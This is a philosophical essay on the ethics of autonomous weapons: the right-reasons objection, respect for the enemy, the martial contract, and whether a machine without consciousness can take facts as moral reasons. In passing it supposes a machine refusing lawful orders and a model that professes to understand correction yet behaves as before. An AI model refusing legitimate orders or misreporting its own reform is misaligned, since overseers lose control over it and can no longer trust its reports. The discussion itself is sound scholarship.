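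Whether Young is right about ordinary troops depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason, compared with killing for a bad one. Suppose nine soldiers in ten kill for the right reasons and the tenth kills out of hatred. Replacing them with weapons would remove one hateful killing, but all ten killings would then be open to the objection that nobody did them for the right reasons. If motives are all that matters, the exchange is worthwhile only if killing out of hatred is more than ten times as objectionable as killing for no reason. If half the soldiers killed out of hatred, the threshold would fall to twice as objectionable. So someone who thinks most soldiers have decent reasons can resist Young's conclusion, unless she also thinks that avoiding bad reasons matters far more than securing good ones. That view isn't unreasonable, since many people would be much more disturbed by the racist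 than by the sociopath.

Simpson (2024) argues in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (*Res Publica*) that there is very good reason to consider the argument unsound. In the version set out above, the conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise. The first is an obvious candidate because it relies heavily on the two soldiers, and people may dislike both of them for reasons that have nothing to do with a faultless weapon.

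### Whose decision is it?

The second premise is that the weapon makes decisions. Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. As Skerker et al. report his view, such a weapon never genuinely decides anything. It carries out conditional orders that people wrote into it earlier, such as "if a vehicle of this type enters this area, attack it". If that is right, the weapon has no more reasons for what it does than a bullet has, and only the reasons of the people behind it matter.

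Skerker and colleagues object that Robillard is wrong to assign responsibility to the designers. Soldiers face the enemies who use a weapon, but they have no comparable relationship with its designers. Otherwise, the authors say, soldiers under attack from an aircraft could permissibly kill a retired engineer who had helped design it thirty years before. This is a good objection to blaming the designers, but it doesn't apply to the more common version of the view, which treats the weapon as a tool of the officer who switches it on.

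That version is plausible for artillery. Suppose an officer orders her guns to shell a trench because the enemy is firing from it. She doesn't know who is in the trench, and one of the men there may be trying to surrender as the shells fall. Still, she has a reason for attacking that place at that moment, and the shell doesn't select its own target. The right-reasons objection therefore doesn't apply to artillery, or to a missile flying to fixed coordinates, so long as a person chose the target for good reasons. But it would apply to a gun crew who fired out of hatred, so it is an objection to certain motives as much as to certain machines.

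Suppose the officer sends an autonomous weapon into the wounded fighter's street with orders to attack armed men for the next hour. She sends it because armed men there are shooting at her troops. When the weapon fires at one of them, her reason applies to him as a member of a class, much as the officer's reason for shelling the trench applies to everyone in it. But if he surrenders and the weapon holds its fire, nobody at that moment is treating his surrender as a reason to spare him. At most, somebody decided months ago that surrendering men in general should be spared. The real disagreement seems to be over whether that is enough. A person who writes "do not shoot anyone who surrenders" into a weapon's software may have excellent reasons, and those reasons do explain why this man is alive.

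Young considers the idea that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons, but rejects it as a ground for preferring soldiers. If a weapon does express its commander's reasons, it can also express bad ones. A commander could send it out from hatred of the enemy, and it would then lack the advantage Young claims for it.

The people who deploy such weapons may also stop thinking about what they are doing. *Crimes of Dispassion* cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who warned that people can become "like screws in a machine", helping to cause effects that they can't imagine and wouldn't approve of if they could. An officer who switches on a weapon every morning and reads a list of targets every evening might fit this description. Someone who types coordinates into a missile might fit it too, so the worry applies to much of ordinary modern warfare.

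### Respect for the enemy

While the right-reasons objection is about whoever does the killing, Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, is more concerned with the person killed. He thinks the moral case for using autonomous weapons in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, and that none of the earlier criticisms he considers shows that using them there is always wrong. But he also thinks the common intuition that it would be wrong for a robot to kill people even in those settings has some merit.

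Sparrow's argument draws on Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel held that hostility is a relation between persons, even in war, and that only facts about the person it is directed at can justify it. A soldier may shoot at the fighter in the doorway because he is fighting, but she may not attack his parents to demoralise him, since they have done nothing to make themselves targets. Sparrow concludes that attackers must stand in some interpersonal relationship with the people they attack, and acknowledge what makes those people legitimate targets.

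Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon partly by the uncertainty that remains, even when it works perfectly, about whom it will attack and why. In his view, the officer who launches it therefore hasn't decided that the particular man it kills should die, and the robot isn't the kind of thing that can decide this in the relevant sense. In a passage that Skerker and colleagues quote, he concludes that in a fundamental sense nobody has decided whether the man lives or dies.

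Sparrow acknowledges that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If an officer is merely using the robot to kill, she can still have the required relationship with her enemy. Skerker and colleagues think this puts Sparrow in a difficult position, because a robot probably couldn't come between the officer and her target unless it were a full moral agent, and a full moral agent could acknowledge the target's humanity for itself.

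Sparrow therefore relies partly on convention. Whether treatment is respectful depends partly on what people generally take it to express. There is no deep reason why a salute should show respect, but a soldier who pointedly refuses to salute still insults his officer. Sparrow interprets the widespread revulsion at killer robots as a shared belief that using them is incompatible with respect for the enemy. He admits that this makes the case against the weapons weaker than some critics suppose, but he thinks it still supports the demand for a ban.

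Conventions can be morally important, as those against mistreating the enemy's dead are, but they can also change. British naval officers once thought submarines underhand, and few people now think it disrespectful to serve in one. If the public got used to autonomous weapons, this part of Sparrow's argument would lose its force, even though the weapons themselves hadn't changed. Skerker and colleagues also warn against treating surveys of public feeling as decisive. Public revulsion at autonomous weapons might be a response to a real wrong, or it might owe more to films, and finding out which would take an argument that didn't start from the revulsion.

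Jenkins and Purves (2016) replied in the same journal, also under the title *Robots and Respect*. They argue that Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Their paper with Skerker lists features that trouble critics of autonomous weapons but are also found in long-range weapons. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a barracks may not know who is inside, and it may not yet be settled who will be there when the missile arrives. She has no personal relationship with any of them. If launching the missile is compatible with respect, it is hard to see how using an autonomous weapon could be disrespectful on these grounds.

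I think Sparrow's best answer would be that the officer's missile will hit the barracks she chose, whereas something other than her choice determines which building an autonomous weapon strikes. But this difference is one of degree. Some anti-ship missiles switch on their own radar as they approach and home in on a ship that matches their target criteria, so the officer who fired one may not know exactly which ship it will hit.

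Jenkins and Purves also argue that respect can favour autonomous weapons. If it would be permissible to send soldiers, and weapons would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons seems consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it. They think it quite likely that weapons would kill fewer civilians, and cite AlphaGo and IBM's quiz program Watson as evidence that machines can outperform people without understanding what they are doing. Sparrow replies that we should not look only at the civilians who are spared, because a weapon may be evil in itself if it fails to acknowledge the humanity of the people it attacks. Skerker and colleagues find this unconvincing. They argue that poison gas, napalm and flamethrowers are cruel to their victims, but a robot that shoots a man with an ordinary bullet is no crueller than a soldier who does the same.

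Soldiers' own interests also matter. Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser have argued that societies often exploit soldiers by making them take on terrible moral decisions, and Jenkins and Purves note that replacing soldiers with weapons might relieve them of this burden. Purves and colleagues were more doubtful in 2015. They thought the burden was a reason to recruit only people who can reasonably make such decisions, but didn't think it followed that armies should use things with no moral feelings.

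### The martial contract

Skerker and colleagues reject Sparrow's reasoning but agree with him that autonomous weapons disrespect the enemy. They explain the disrespect in terms of an implicit agreement between soldiers, which they call the martial contract.

The authors begin with policing. People have a claim not to be seized and locked up. In a just state, they cede part of that claim to the police, because the police couldn't otherwise protect anyone's rights. A police officer who follows the rules can then arrest a suspect without wronging him. The duty to support just institutions also applies abroad, so a tourist should obey the local police. The authors apply the same reasoning to war. Soldiers on each side cede to the other their claim not to be targeted, so that both sides can protect their own people. This agreement is hypothetical and limited. If soldiers gave up their right to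 life entirely, anyone could kill them, so the authors hold that they cede it only to enemies who represent a basically just state and follow the rules of war.

The next step in the argument excludes machines. A permission to kill makes sense only for someone who can also have duties, so a soldier can cede his claim only to a being of that kind. Such a being must be able to recognise moral reasons, restrain itself because of them, and appreciate the value of a human life. The authors think people can appreciate that value because they know what it is to have projects and to face death. They quote Robert Nozick's remark that "his is the only life he has", and argue that nobody could grasp what this means for another person unless his own life mattered to him. A machine may be able to tell a living man from a dead one, but it has no life of its own to value. They think it is even worse placed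 in this respect than a sociopath, who at least cares about himself.

An officer's permission to kill therefore doesn't allow her to delegate the killing to a machine. The authors compare her to an accountant who may read a client's financial papers but may not send them to another firm. In their view, a soldier who shoots the fighter while he is firing from the doorway doesn't wrong him, and he can't reasonably resent the soldier. An autonomous weapon that shoots him at that same moment does wrong him, and he can reasonably resent the officer who deployed it. Once he has surrendered, nobody may shoot him, so the contract makes no difference.

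The right-reasons objection also applies to soldiers who act for no moral reason. This argument avoids that problem because it requires only that soldiers be capable of acting for moral reasons. It also gives a clear answer about long-range weapons. When a gunner fires a shell, the gunner does all the targeting. A missile officer on a submarine may never see the people she kills, but she can think about what their lives are worth to them, which is enough according to the argument.

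The boundary is less clear for the anti-ship missile with its own radar. If the officer is still the one targeting the ship, she may also be the one targeting when she sends an autonomous weapon into a single street for an hour. The authors consider the objection that a weapon is either too simple to be an agent, and so just a tool, or sophisticated enough to obey the rules of war, and so a moral agent that soldiers could cede their rights to. They accept that a simple weapon is just a tool, but reply that a sophisticated one could follow the rules as well as soldiers do, by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster, without being a moral agent.

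That is a reasonable reply, but if we accept its first half, a crude weapon is a mere tool that doesn't breach the contract, while a sophisticated one that recognises surrender and spares civilians wrongs everyone it kills. An army that took the contract seriously might therefore have a reason to use the cruder weapon, just as it seemed to have a reason to keep the mine that kills children. Other reasons could outweigh this one, but it is very hard to believe that a soldier under attack would agree that the army had such a reason at all.

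A more basic difficulty is that a soldier thinking of his own interests might well prefer to face autonomous weapons if they were better at recognising surrender. This matters because the authors justify the contract partly by its benefits to soldiers, who can do their duty without suffering needless violence. The authors would say that his preference is irrelevant, because ceding a right to a machine is a category mistake. But he could cede his claim to the enemy officer instead and let her use any means that keeps to the rules, much as a client lets an accountant use software.

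The contract also rests on the moral equality of combatants, the disputed view that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to kill. Jeff McMahan and other critics deny that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have this permission. Skerker and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, and they set aside the harder question of conscripts, who never chose to be soldiers. They say they aim to explain an aversion that people who believe in moral equality will feel whether or not that belief is right. But they also claim to have found a genuine objection to the weapons, which would require the contract to justify the aversion as well as describe how soldiers think. One of them admits to not sharing the aversion, at least when the alternative is death at the hands of a terrorist.

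If engineers built a weapon that valued its own life and understood what death meant to others, soldiers could cede their rights to it, but its makers could hardly treat it as equipment. Madock describes a similar problem for Sparrow's earlier argument about responsibility. A machine that could answer for its actions as a person does would deserve the same consideration as a person, so using it in place of a human soldier would still mean sending someone to war.

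### Which human is the standard?

All these arguments contrast the machine with a human soldier. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) objects that critics idealise this soldier as someone who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Hardly anyone in combat is like that, so a machine's failure to match the ideal is little help in deciding whether to prefer it to the people who actually fight. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a similar point about standards. As *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* puts his view, a robot has to perform better than the average soldier but doesn't have to be morally perfect.

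This is a strong reply to anyone who prefers soldiers because of the reasons they act on. It also supports Young, since the more often soldiers kill out of fury or revenge, the less is lost by replacing them. How often they do is an empirical question, and philosophers can't settle it by describing a good soldier and a bad one.

This reply is weaker against the martial contract, which requires only that a soldier be capable of understanding what a life is worth. A terrified nineteen-year-old who shoots without thinking still has that capacity. But the authors may be idealising soldiers here too. They remark that teenagers tend to behave recklessly because they think they are invincible, and that a real sense of one's own mortality comes with maturity. Armies recruit many teenagers. If some of them don't yet have this sense, then by the authors' standard their enemies may not have ceded any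 rights to them either.

One might also ask how a capacity helps the man in the doorway if the soldier who kills him doesn't exercise it. Perhaps the best answer is that she might have exercised it. Skerker and colleagues expect a mature moral agent to be able to judge, among other things, when not to use a right. Their example is a landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant but waits because the tenant is seriously ill. They don't rest their case against machines on this ability, but it may be the most attractive part of their account. The soldier may lawfully kill the man while he is still shooting, but she might see that he is very young and badly frightened, and call on him to surrender. A designer could program a weapon to offer a warning in cases like his, but only if the designer had thought of them beforehand. The importance of this possibility depends partly on how often real soldiers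 show such mercy, and on how many lives an army would have to risk to preserve it.

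## Could a machine without consciousness take facts as moral reasons?

Critics of the right-reasons objection mostly don't dispute its premise that an autonomous weapon can't act for reasons at all. That premise would be false if a machine could take the wounded man's surrender as a reason not to shoot him. Nobody expects armies to build weapons that have feelings, so the machine would have to do this without them.

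Purves and colleagues cite two accounts of what it is to take a fact as a reason. On T. M. Scanlon's account, it is a belief-like attitude, roughly that the fact counts in favour of some act. Such an attitude doesn't have to feel like anything. A soldier still believes that surrender counts against shooting while she is asleep or thinking about something else. The attitude's effect on her conduct when a man surrenders seems to be what matters. It stops her from firing and leads her to shout at a comrade who is still aiming, look for a safe way to take him prisoner, and think again if a grenade rolls out of his sleeve.

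A weapon whose software blocks the trigger whenever it classifies someone as surrendering barely takes surrender as a moral reason, because the block has one effect and no connection with anything else the weapon does. The problem is how little the block does, not the weapon's lack of conscious experience, and engineers could write a program in which the classification did much more.

Mark Schroeder's account relies on attention instead. A person takes a fact as a reason when it strikes her as salient, so that it stands out from the rest of the scene. "Strikes" might refer to an experience, like the jolt of seeing a child run into the road, or only to the fact's effect on her attention and conduct, since drivers sometimes brake before they feel anything. If that effect is enough, software that ranks a raised hand above muzzle flashes and changes its plans accordingly comes close to meeting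 the condition. But the condition is then rather too easy to meet, since a spam filter gives great weight to the word "lottery" and hardly anyone thinks it takes the word as a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether the filter lacks experience or just a much richer set of connected attitudes.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly as a person does but has no experiences. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling any pain. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". She thinks they can't govern themselves or respond to reasons because they aren't sentient, meaning they can't feel pleasure or pain. She concludes that they aren't moral agents.

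Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) quotes the core of this reasoning before disputing it. In Véliz's view, people who respond to a moral reason "feel the pull" of it. When they think about doing something, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves them. They don't need to have felt every kind of pain, so a soldier who has never been shot can still see why a wound matters. But they do need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. On this view, a weapon without that sense could hold a complete file on gunshot injuries, and nothing in the file would matter to it.

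This would explain what the spam filter lacks. It also withstands the objection that people often act for reasons without feeling anything at the time. The exhausted soldier feels no pity when she holds her fire, but she has felt pain and pity before, and Véliz can say that her decision still depends on that. Two of the three 2015 authors, Jenkins and Purves, have since argued something similar. According to Semler, they claimed in 2017, writing with Brian Talbot, that robots can't act for reasons because they aren't conscious.

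Psychopathy seems to be the nearest thing to a real test. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, sharing that feeling to some degree. On one common description, people with psychopathy have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola contrasts them with autistic people, who she says show the reverse pattern, and concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. If she is right, someone could recognise that a man is terrified and still be unable to take his terror as a reason.

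Jeanette Kennett drew a different lesson from autism in 2002. She took autistic people to lack empathy, observed that they still deliberate and make moral judgments, and concluded that moral agency doesn't require empathy. She and Aaltola can't both be right about autism, and there is reason to distrust both descriptions. Van Grunsven (2026) points out in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that people have long misread autistic people's expressions as meaningless or psychologically thin.

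The evidence about psychopathy is also hard to interpret. Psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but lack the motivation to act on them, a possibility for which Semler cites Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. They would then still be moral agents, though bad ones. Paul Litton, however, describes a wide range of deficits in how psychopaths govern their own conduct, so their difficulty with moral reasons may be part of a general difficulty with reasons. The sociopathic soldier in the 2015 paper, who follows every rule but does not see another person's pain as a reason, is a much simpler case than the people researchers study.

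Such research could also show only a limited amount about machines, because people with psychopathy are conscious and feel pleasures and pains of their own, which Véliz thinks is enough for competent moral agency. If they can't take other people's suffering as a reason, then having feelings of one's own isn't enough, and if they can, then sharing other people's feelings isn't necessary. Neither result would show whether a being with no feelings at all could take suffering as a reason.

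### A robot with everything except experience

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues against Véliz, who supervised it. Semler's published paper imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, meaning one that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The engineers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. It may have what Ned Block calls access consciousness, which only means that its information is available for reasoning and memory. Semler argues that the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency seems to require.

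Semler begins with intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. In one of the paper's examples, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, but holding that belief does not feel like anything. Desires are harder to separate from consciousness because some theories tie them to pleasure. Semler replies that any pleasure from satisfying a desire is an effect of the satisfaction, not part of the desire. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Her further desire to share what she knows may not feel like anything either.

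These examples show that a particular belief or desire can exist without feeling like anything. But Kaitlyn and Thea have rich conscious lives, and it is less obvious that a being that had never enjoyed or minded anything could want something. It could on the common view that a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, but not if wanting has to begin with liking and disliking. The example of Thea's marker can't settle which view is right.

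The robot would also need moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, and compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but in his view she would miss those that depend on what colours look like, such as the link between certain colours and calm. Semler thinks this sets the standard too high. The blind woman could learn that blue calms people, and even why, and it would be odd to say that she had no concept of red. Similarly, the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only knowledge of how pain feels. This is fairly convincing as an account of concepts, since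 nobody fully grasps any concept, and people can think about each other's pain without feeling it.

Responding to moral reasons is the capacity closest to moral perception, and Semler divides it into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer one and hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that the bystander's injury is morally relevant. He also has to count it against taking the short path, which is what Scanlon means by treating it as a reason. Finally, that reason has to control what he does, so that he would choose differently if the facts were different. Someone dividing money between two people, for instance, should divide it differently on learning that one had stolen from the other.

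None of this seems to require feelings. People usually feel the pull that Véliz describes, and it makes them quicker and often more accurate, but Semler objects that a feeling can be usual without being necessary. Feelings can also mislead, and people use reflective equilibrium partly to correct them. If we learned that someone had made a long series of sensitive moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would hardly conclude that she had failed to respond to reasons.

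This is the best part of the paper, and it suggests a demanding test for a weapon. The weapon would have to spare a surrendering man even if he couldn't raise his hands. After a faked surrender, it would have to stay cautious without treating every later surrender as fake. The fact that a man is surrendering would also have to affect its other decisions, such as whether to fire at the wall above him. A spam filter would fail any such test. But a sceptic can accept the test and still say that passing it would show only that the weapon behaves as if it took surrender as a reason.

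### Understanding why it matters

The remaining capacity is moral understanding. Someone could respond to moral reasons by following a very good rulebook, without any idea why the rules are as they are. Semler describes what this person would lack using a list of abilities from Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. These are reasoning abilities, and they don't appear to involve feeling.

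The natural objection is that a being with no experience could recite the explanation without seeing its point. Semler answers with examples of people who understand what they haven't lived through. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally. People understand why it would be wrong to hurt an octopus, even though nobody knows what its suffering is like. Conversely, having felt ordinary sadness doesn't equip Mel to understand depression, and a depressed person might reasonably resent the suggestion that it does.

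This is the weakest step in the argument, because everyone in the examples is conscious. People don't know what an octopus feels, but when they suppose it suffers, they suppose it is in a state it dislikes, and they know what disliking is. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn from a chemist which gases stink and warn others about them. She would understand why they were grateful, because she has found other things unpleasant. The robot has never found anything unpleasant, so it would have to accept on authority that pain is bad.

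Semler concedes that nothing now existing has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim that something could is "to some extent, speculative". She therefore shifts the burden of proof to defenders of Véliz's view. She says they have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough for understanding wrongness, and why a slight acquaintance with pain should make it possible to understand the rest of morality, including matters such as equality that don't feel like anything in particular. The second demand is a good one, but the first is easier to meet than she suggests, because Véliz's defenders doubt that a being without feelings could know that pain is bad in the way that people know it.

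She also describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows it did wrong, can explain why and offers compensation. She asks why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. But a critic won't agree that the zombie "knows" it did wrong. The example is useful mainly because it shows how much a being could do without experience, and so how little experience would add.

Even if Semler's argument succeeds, it does not show that the machines armies could buy can take facts as moral reasons. In the thesis, she argues that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems have no beliefs or desires on either of the leading theories of those states, and that they show only minimal moral competence. She adds that delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even when their outputs are reliable, because it turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviour. Her practical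 conclusion is therefore close to that of Purves and colleagues, but her reasons do not depend on whether the machine is conscious.

### Attention without concern

Schroeder's account seemed easier for a machine to satisfy than Scanlon's, because software can rank some features of a scene above others. Van Grunsven gives a reason to think that ranking isn't enough. She writes about courts, but her argument starts from enactivism, a general theory of perception on which having a mind is continuous with being alive. Living things have to keep themselves alive in surroundings that can feed or kill them, so those surroundings matter to them. A hungry animal, for example, sees an apple as something to grab and eat. In her view, nothing would be salient without such a "perspective of concern". If so, a weapon's software could rank the raised hand above everything else in the scene without the hand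 being salient to the weapon.

Van Grunsven argues that software that predicts or decides cases needs countable data, so it tends to reduce a defendant to a set of data points. A judge who meets him may notice something about his life that the general rule didn't allow for. She doesn't claim that judges reliably do this. In the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act came into force, employers won 92% of cases, and she accepts that biased perception can defeat the purpose of a good law.

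Her premise is a strong claim, and many cognitive scientists who think of the mind as a kind of computer would reject it. It may also prove less than it appears to. A bacterium that swims towards sugar keeps itself alive in a world that can harm it, but it has no moral perception, so the weapon must lack more than concern for its own survival. It also lacks the soldier's concern for someone else, and enactivism alone doesn't explain where that concern comes from.

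Sanwoolu (2025) starts from Kant and is much more hopeful. She accepts Vaccarino Bremner's account of practical judgment as the ability to apply principles to cases and to revise the principles when a case fits badly. Sanwoolu thinks transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, have a functional equivalent of this ability. Their self-attention mechanism weighs each word in relation to the others, so a model can distinguish the meaning of "lies" in "Speak no lies" from its meaning in "He lies down".

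To illustrate this, she told Google's Gemini that a man called Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to reason as a Kantian. In Gemini's answer, Harry's principle was to use such an oven even though it wastes energy, and not everyone could act on this because resources would run out. When she asked for other possible principles, one of its suggestions was that Harry couldn't afford a better oven. She counts this as simulated sensitivity to a morally relevant fact. She also notes that Gemini's first answer was mistaken because it relied on the consequences of everyone doing the same, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills.

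The example supports a weaker conclusion than she draws. Her question didn't mention Harry's income, so Gemini raised a possibility that would be relevant if true, rather than identifying a relevant fact about his situation. That is also useful, but it is closer to moral imagination than to perception. Self-attention helps with classing, in the four-part distinction, but it can't be what makes judgment practical, because it sorts out the meaning of words just as well when a model is writing a recipe.

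The charge that Gemini takes nothing as a reason would not trouble Sanwoolu, because she agrees that it isn't a moral agent. She told the University of Kansas, for *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, that such systems can imitate people without becoming moral agents, and compared them with children who copy honest adults before they understand honesty. She claims that imitation may be good enough for us to give machines moral constraints. It is therefore important to know how far we can trust the imitation.

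Graff (2024) doubts that anyone could know this. Graff leaves full moral agency aside and asks only whether a machine could reliably do the right thing across a wide range of situations. People manage it partly through the shared sense of similarity that McDowell described, which Graff traces to a common biology and upbringing, or what Wittgenstein called a form of life. This shared background also lets people learn much from a few examples, a tone of voice or a question such as "How would you feel?" A network usually gets only labels, so it may learn the wrong pattern, like the imagined network that spared people near white cloth. Graff's own example is a care robot that is meant to keep a patient away from gluten but learns to stop him buying anything shaped like a loaf.

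Graff accepts that a trained machine could in principle act as well as a good person, but argues that nobody could be confident of this beforehand. We judge a person's moral competence by the reasons she gives and how she takes correction, as well as by her record. Graff holds that a network offers neither such reasons nor such responses to correction. This part of the argument is already dated, because people now correct language models in words, ask them to imagine another person's point of view, and get fluent answers. But these answers may not mean what they would mean from a person. When a soldier says that she sees why she shouldn't have fired, this is some evidence about what she will do next time. A model trained on huge amounts of human explanation might produce the same words just as well and then behave as before, so testers would have to check whether its statements predict its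 behavior.

This argument barely relies on consciousness, which makes it harder for an engineer to dismiss than Véliz's. It also allows for exceptions. Graff thinks machines might be suitable for public decisions that ought to be impersonal, such as sharing out scarce treatment after a disaster, where most countries already use checklists or decision trees. But Graff excludes public decisions that call for discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, for example, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms when they should have asked whether a particular parent had made an honest mistake. Telling whether a half-raised hand is a surrender also calls for discretion, even though war can seem impersonal because soldiers act for a state and rarely know the people they shoot at.

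### The dilemma of the conscious weapon

One could also describe what the machine lacks without mentioning feelings or a form of life. Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that moral judgment involves standing back from one's own motives and asking whether it would be good to act on them. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, can't ask whether maximising the reward is right. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks replies that even a machine certain of our preferences should be able to ask whether satisfying them is right, since whole societies have preferred terrible things. He sees no reason to think that such a machine is impossible, but an army might not want a weapon that could question its aims, because it might refuse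 lawful orders as well as unlawful ones.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that artificial agents will raise serious difficulties whether or not they are conscious. If they aren't, they will plausibly lack mental capacities that people need to make moral decisions, such as empathy. If they are, that worry is smaller, but they may have moral standing, and their makers will have created them to serve other people. A weapon that felt something of the wounded man's fear might be able to spare him for the right reason, but the army would be sending into combat a being that could suffer and had no choice about joining or leaving.

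Semler's robot is meant to escape this dilemma by responding to moral reasons without having any experiences its makers would have to worry about. This works only if moral standing requires consciousness and moral agency doesn't. She leaves open whether moral standing requires consciousness, and notes that on some views it doesn't, in which case her robot would have some rights.

Consciousness would not guarantee that a weapon made good decisions. A weapon that could feel pity could presumably also feel fear and anger, and the absence of those emotions is one of the main reasons an army might prefer machines to soldiers.

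## How well do human soldiers perceive what matters morally?

One morning during the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was lying in a ditch near Huesca, about a hundred yards from the enemy trench. A man jumped out of the trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire. In *Looking back on the Spanish war*, Orwell (1943) explains that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but that a man in this state isn't a Fascist. He is "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

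The man wasn't surrendering. He was presumably taking a message to an officer, and the laws of war allowed Orwell to kill him, so no rule required Orwell to hold his fire. Orwell says he didn't shoot partly because of the trousers, but also that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own lines while some aeroplanes distracted the enemy. He says the incident demonstrates "nothing very much", because this kind of thing happens all the time in war.

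In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) sets Orwell's story beside four others from the two world wars. The poet Wilfred Owen and his comrades didn't shoot a German who came running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out, because he looked too funny. At Anzio, Raleigh Trevelyan told one of his men to scare off a German wandering about enjoying the sunrise. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, was aiming at an Austrian officer when the Austrian lit a cigarette, and Lussu found he wanted one too. He believed it was his duty to fire, but killing a lone man like that seemed to him to be murder. He asked his corporal whether he would shoot instead, and the corporal also refused.

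Walzer thinks these soldiers recognised something important, that the man in front of them was not a threat to anybody at that moment. But he doesn't think the man had regained his right not to be attacked. A soldier has allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man, so his enemies may shoot him even in his bath. Sparing him is an act of kindness, and Walzer calls such decisions "more passionate than principled". He also notices that Orwell wrote that you don't "feel like" shooting such a man, not that you shouldn't. Orwell clearly felt reluctant, but it is less clear that he took the man's likeness to himself as a moral reason not to shoot.

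Armies have sometimes tried to turn this kind of reluctance into a rule. Francis Lieber's code of conduct for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on sentries except to drive them in. Walzer thinks such limits don't last because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, while the weaker side needs ambushes and surprise. Without a lasting rule, the man with the trousers depends on the discernment of whoever is aiming at him.

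The five stories can't show how reliable this protection is, because they come from men who wrote well and chose to write about the incident. Soldiers who did shoot in such situations had less reason to mention it. In one of the stories, Robert Graves saw a German bathing and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, but he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. Sparing an enemy could also endanger others. After Trevelyan let a German go, a sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

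### Did most soldiers refuse to fire?

S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, made a much larger claim about reluctance to kill. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he reported that only 15 to 25 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical battle, mainly because their civilian upbringing had taught them not to kill. Walzer and many other writers have repeated the claim without questioning it.

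Historians now dispute the figures. Roger Spiller's *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988) found no sign in Marshall's surviving notes that he had collected such statistics, and an officer who had accompanied him to interviews couldn't remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen's *Killing for Their Country* (2008) examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the same war and found no comparable problem.

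Even accurate figures would be weak evidence about moral perception. A soldier might not fire because he can't see a target, is too frightened to raise his head, or doesn't want to reveal his position. Walzer himself points out that the five men in his stories could explain why they held back, while Marshall's soldiers rarely could.

### Mistaking a tool for a gun

In 1999, New York police officers shot and killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man who had reached for his wallet. Psychologists have since run many experiments on this kind of mistake, in which someone misidentifies an object.

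Keith Payne's *Prejudice and Perception* (2001) described two experiments, each with about thirty students. A Black or a white face appeared on a screen for a fifth of a second, followed by a picture of either a gun or a hand tool, and the student had to say which it was. Students recognised guns faster after a Black face. When Payne gave them only half a second to answer, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one.

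*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll et al., 2002) used a video game in which a Black or white man appeared in an ordinary setting, holding either a gun or something harmless like a phone. Players pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire, and lost the most points for failing to shoot an armed man. In the first study, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to respond. They shot armed men faster if the men were Black, and decided not to shoot unarmed men faster if the men were white. In a second study, players had only 630 milliseconds, and the bias appeared in their mistakes rather than their speed. The size of the bias depended on how strongly players thought the wider culture linked Black people with danger, but not on their own prejudice. In a later study, Black and white adults were biased to a similar degree. A stereotype may therefore make people see less accurately even if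 they reject it.

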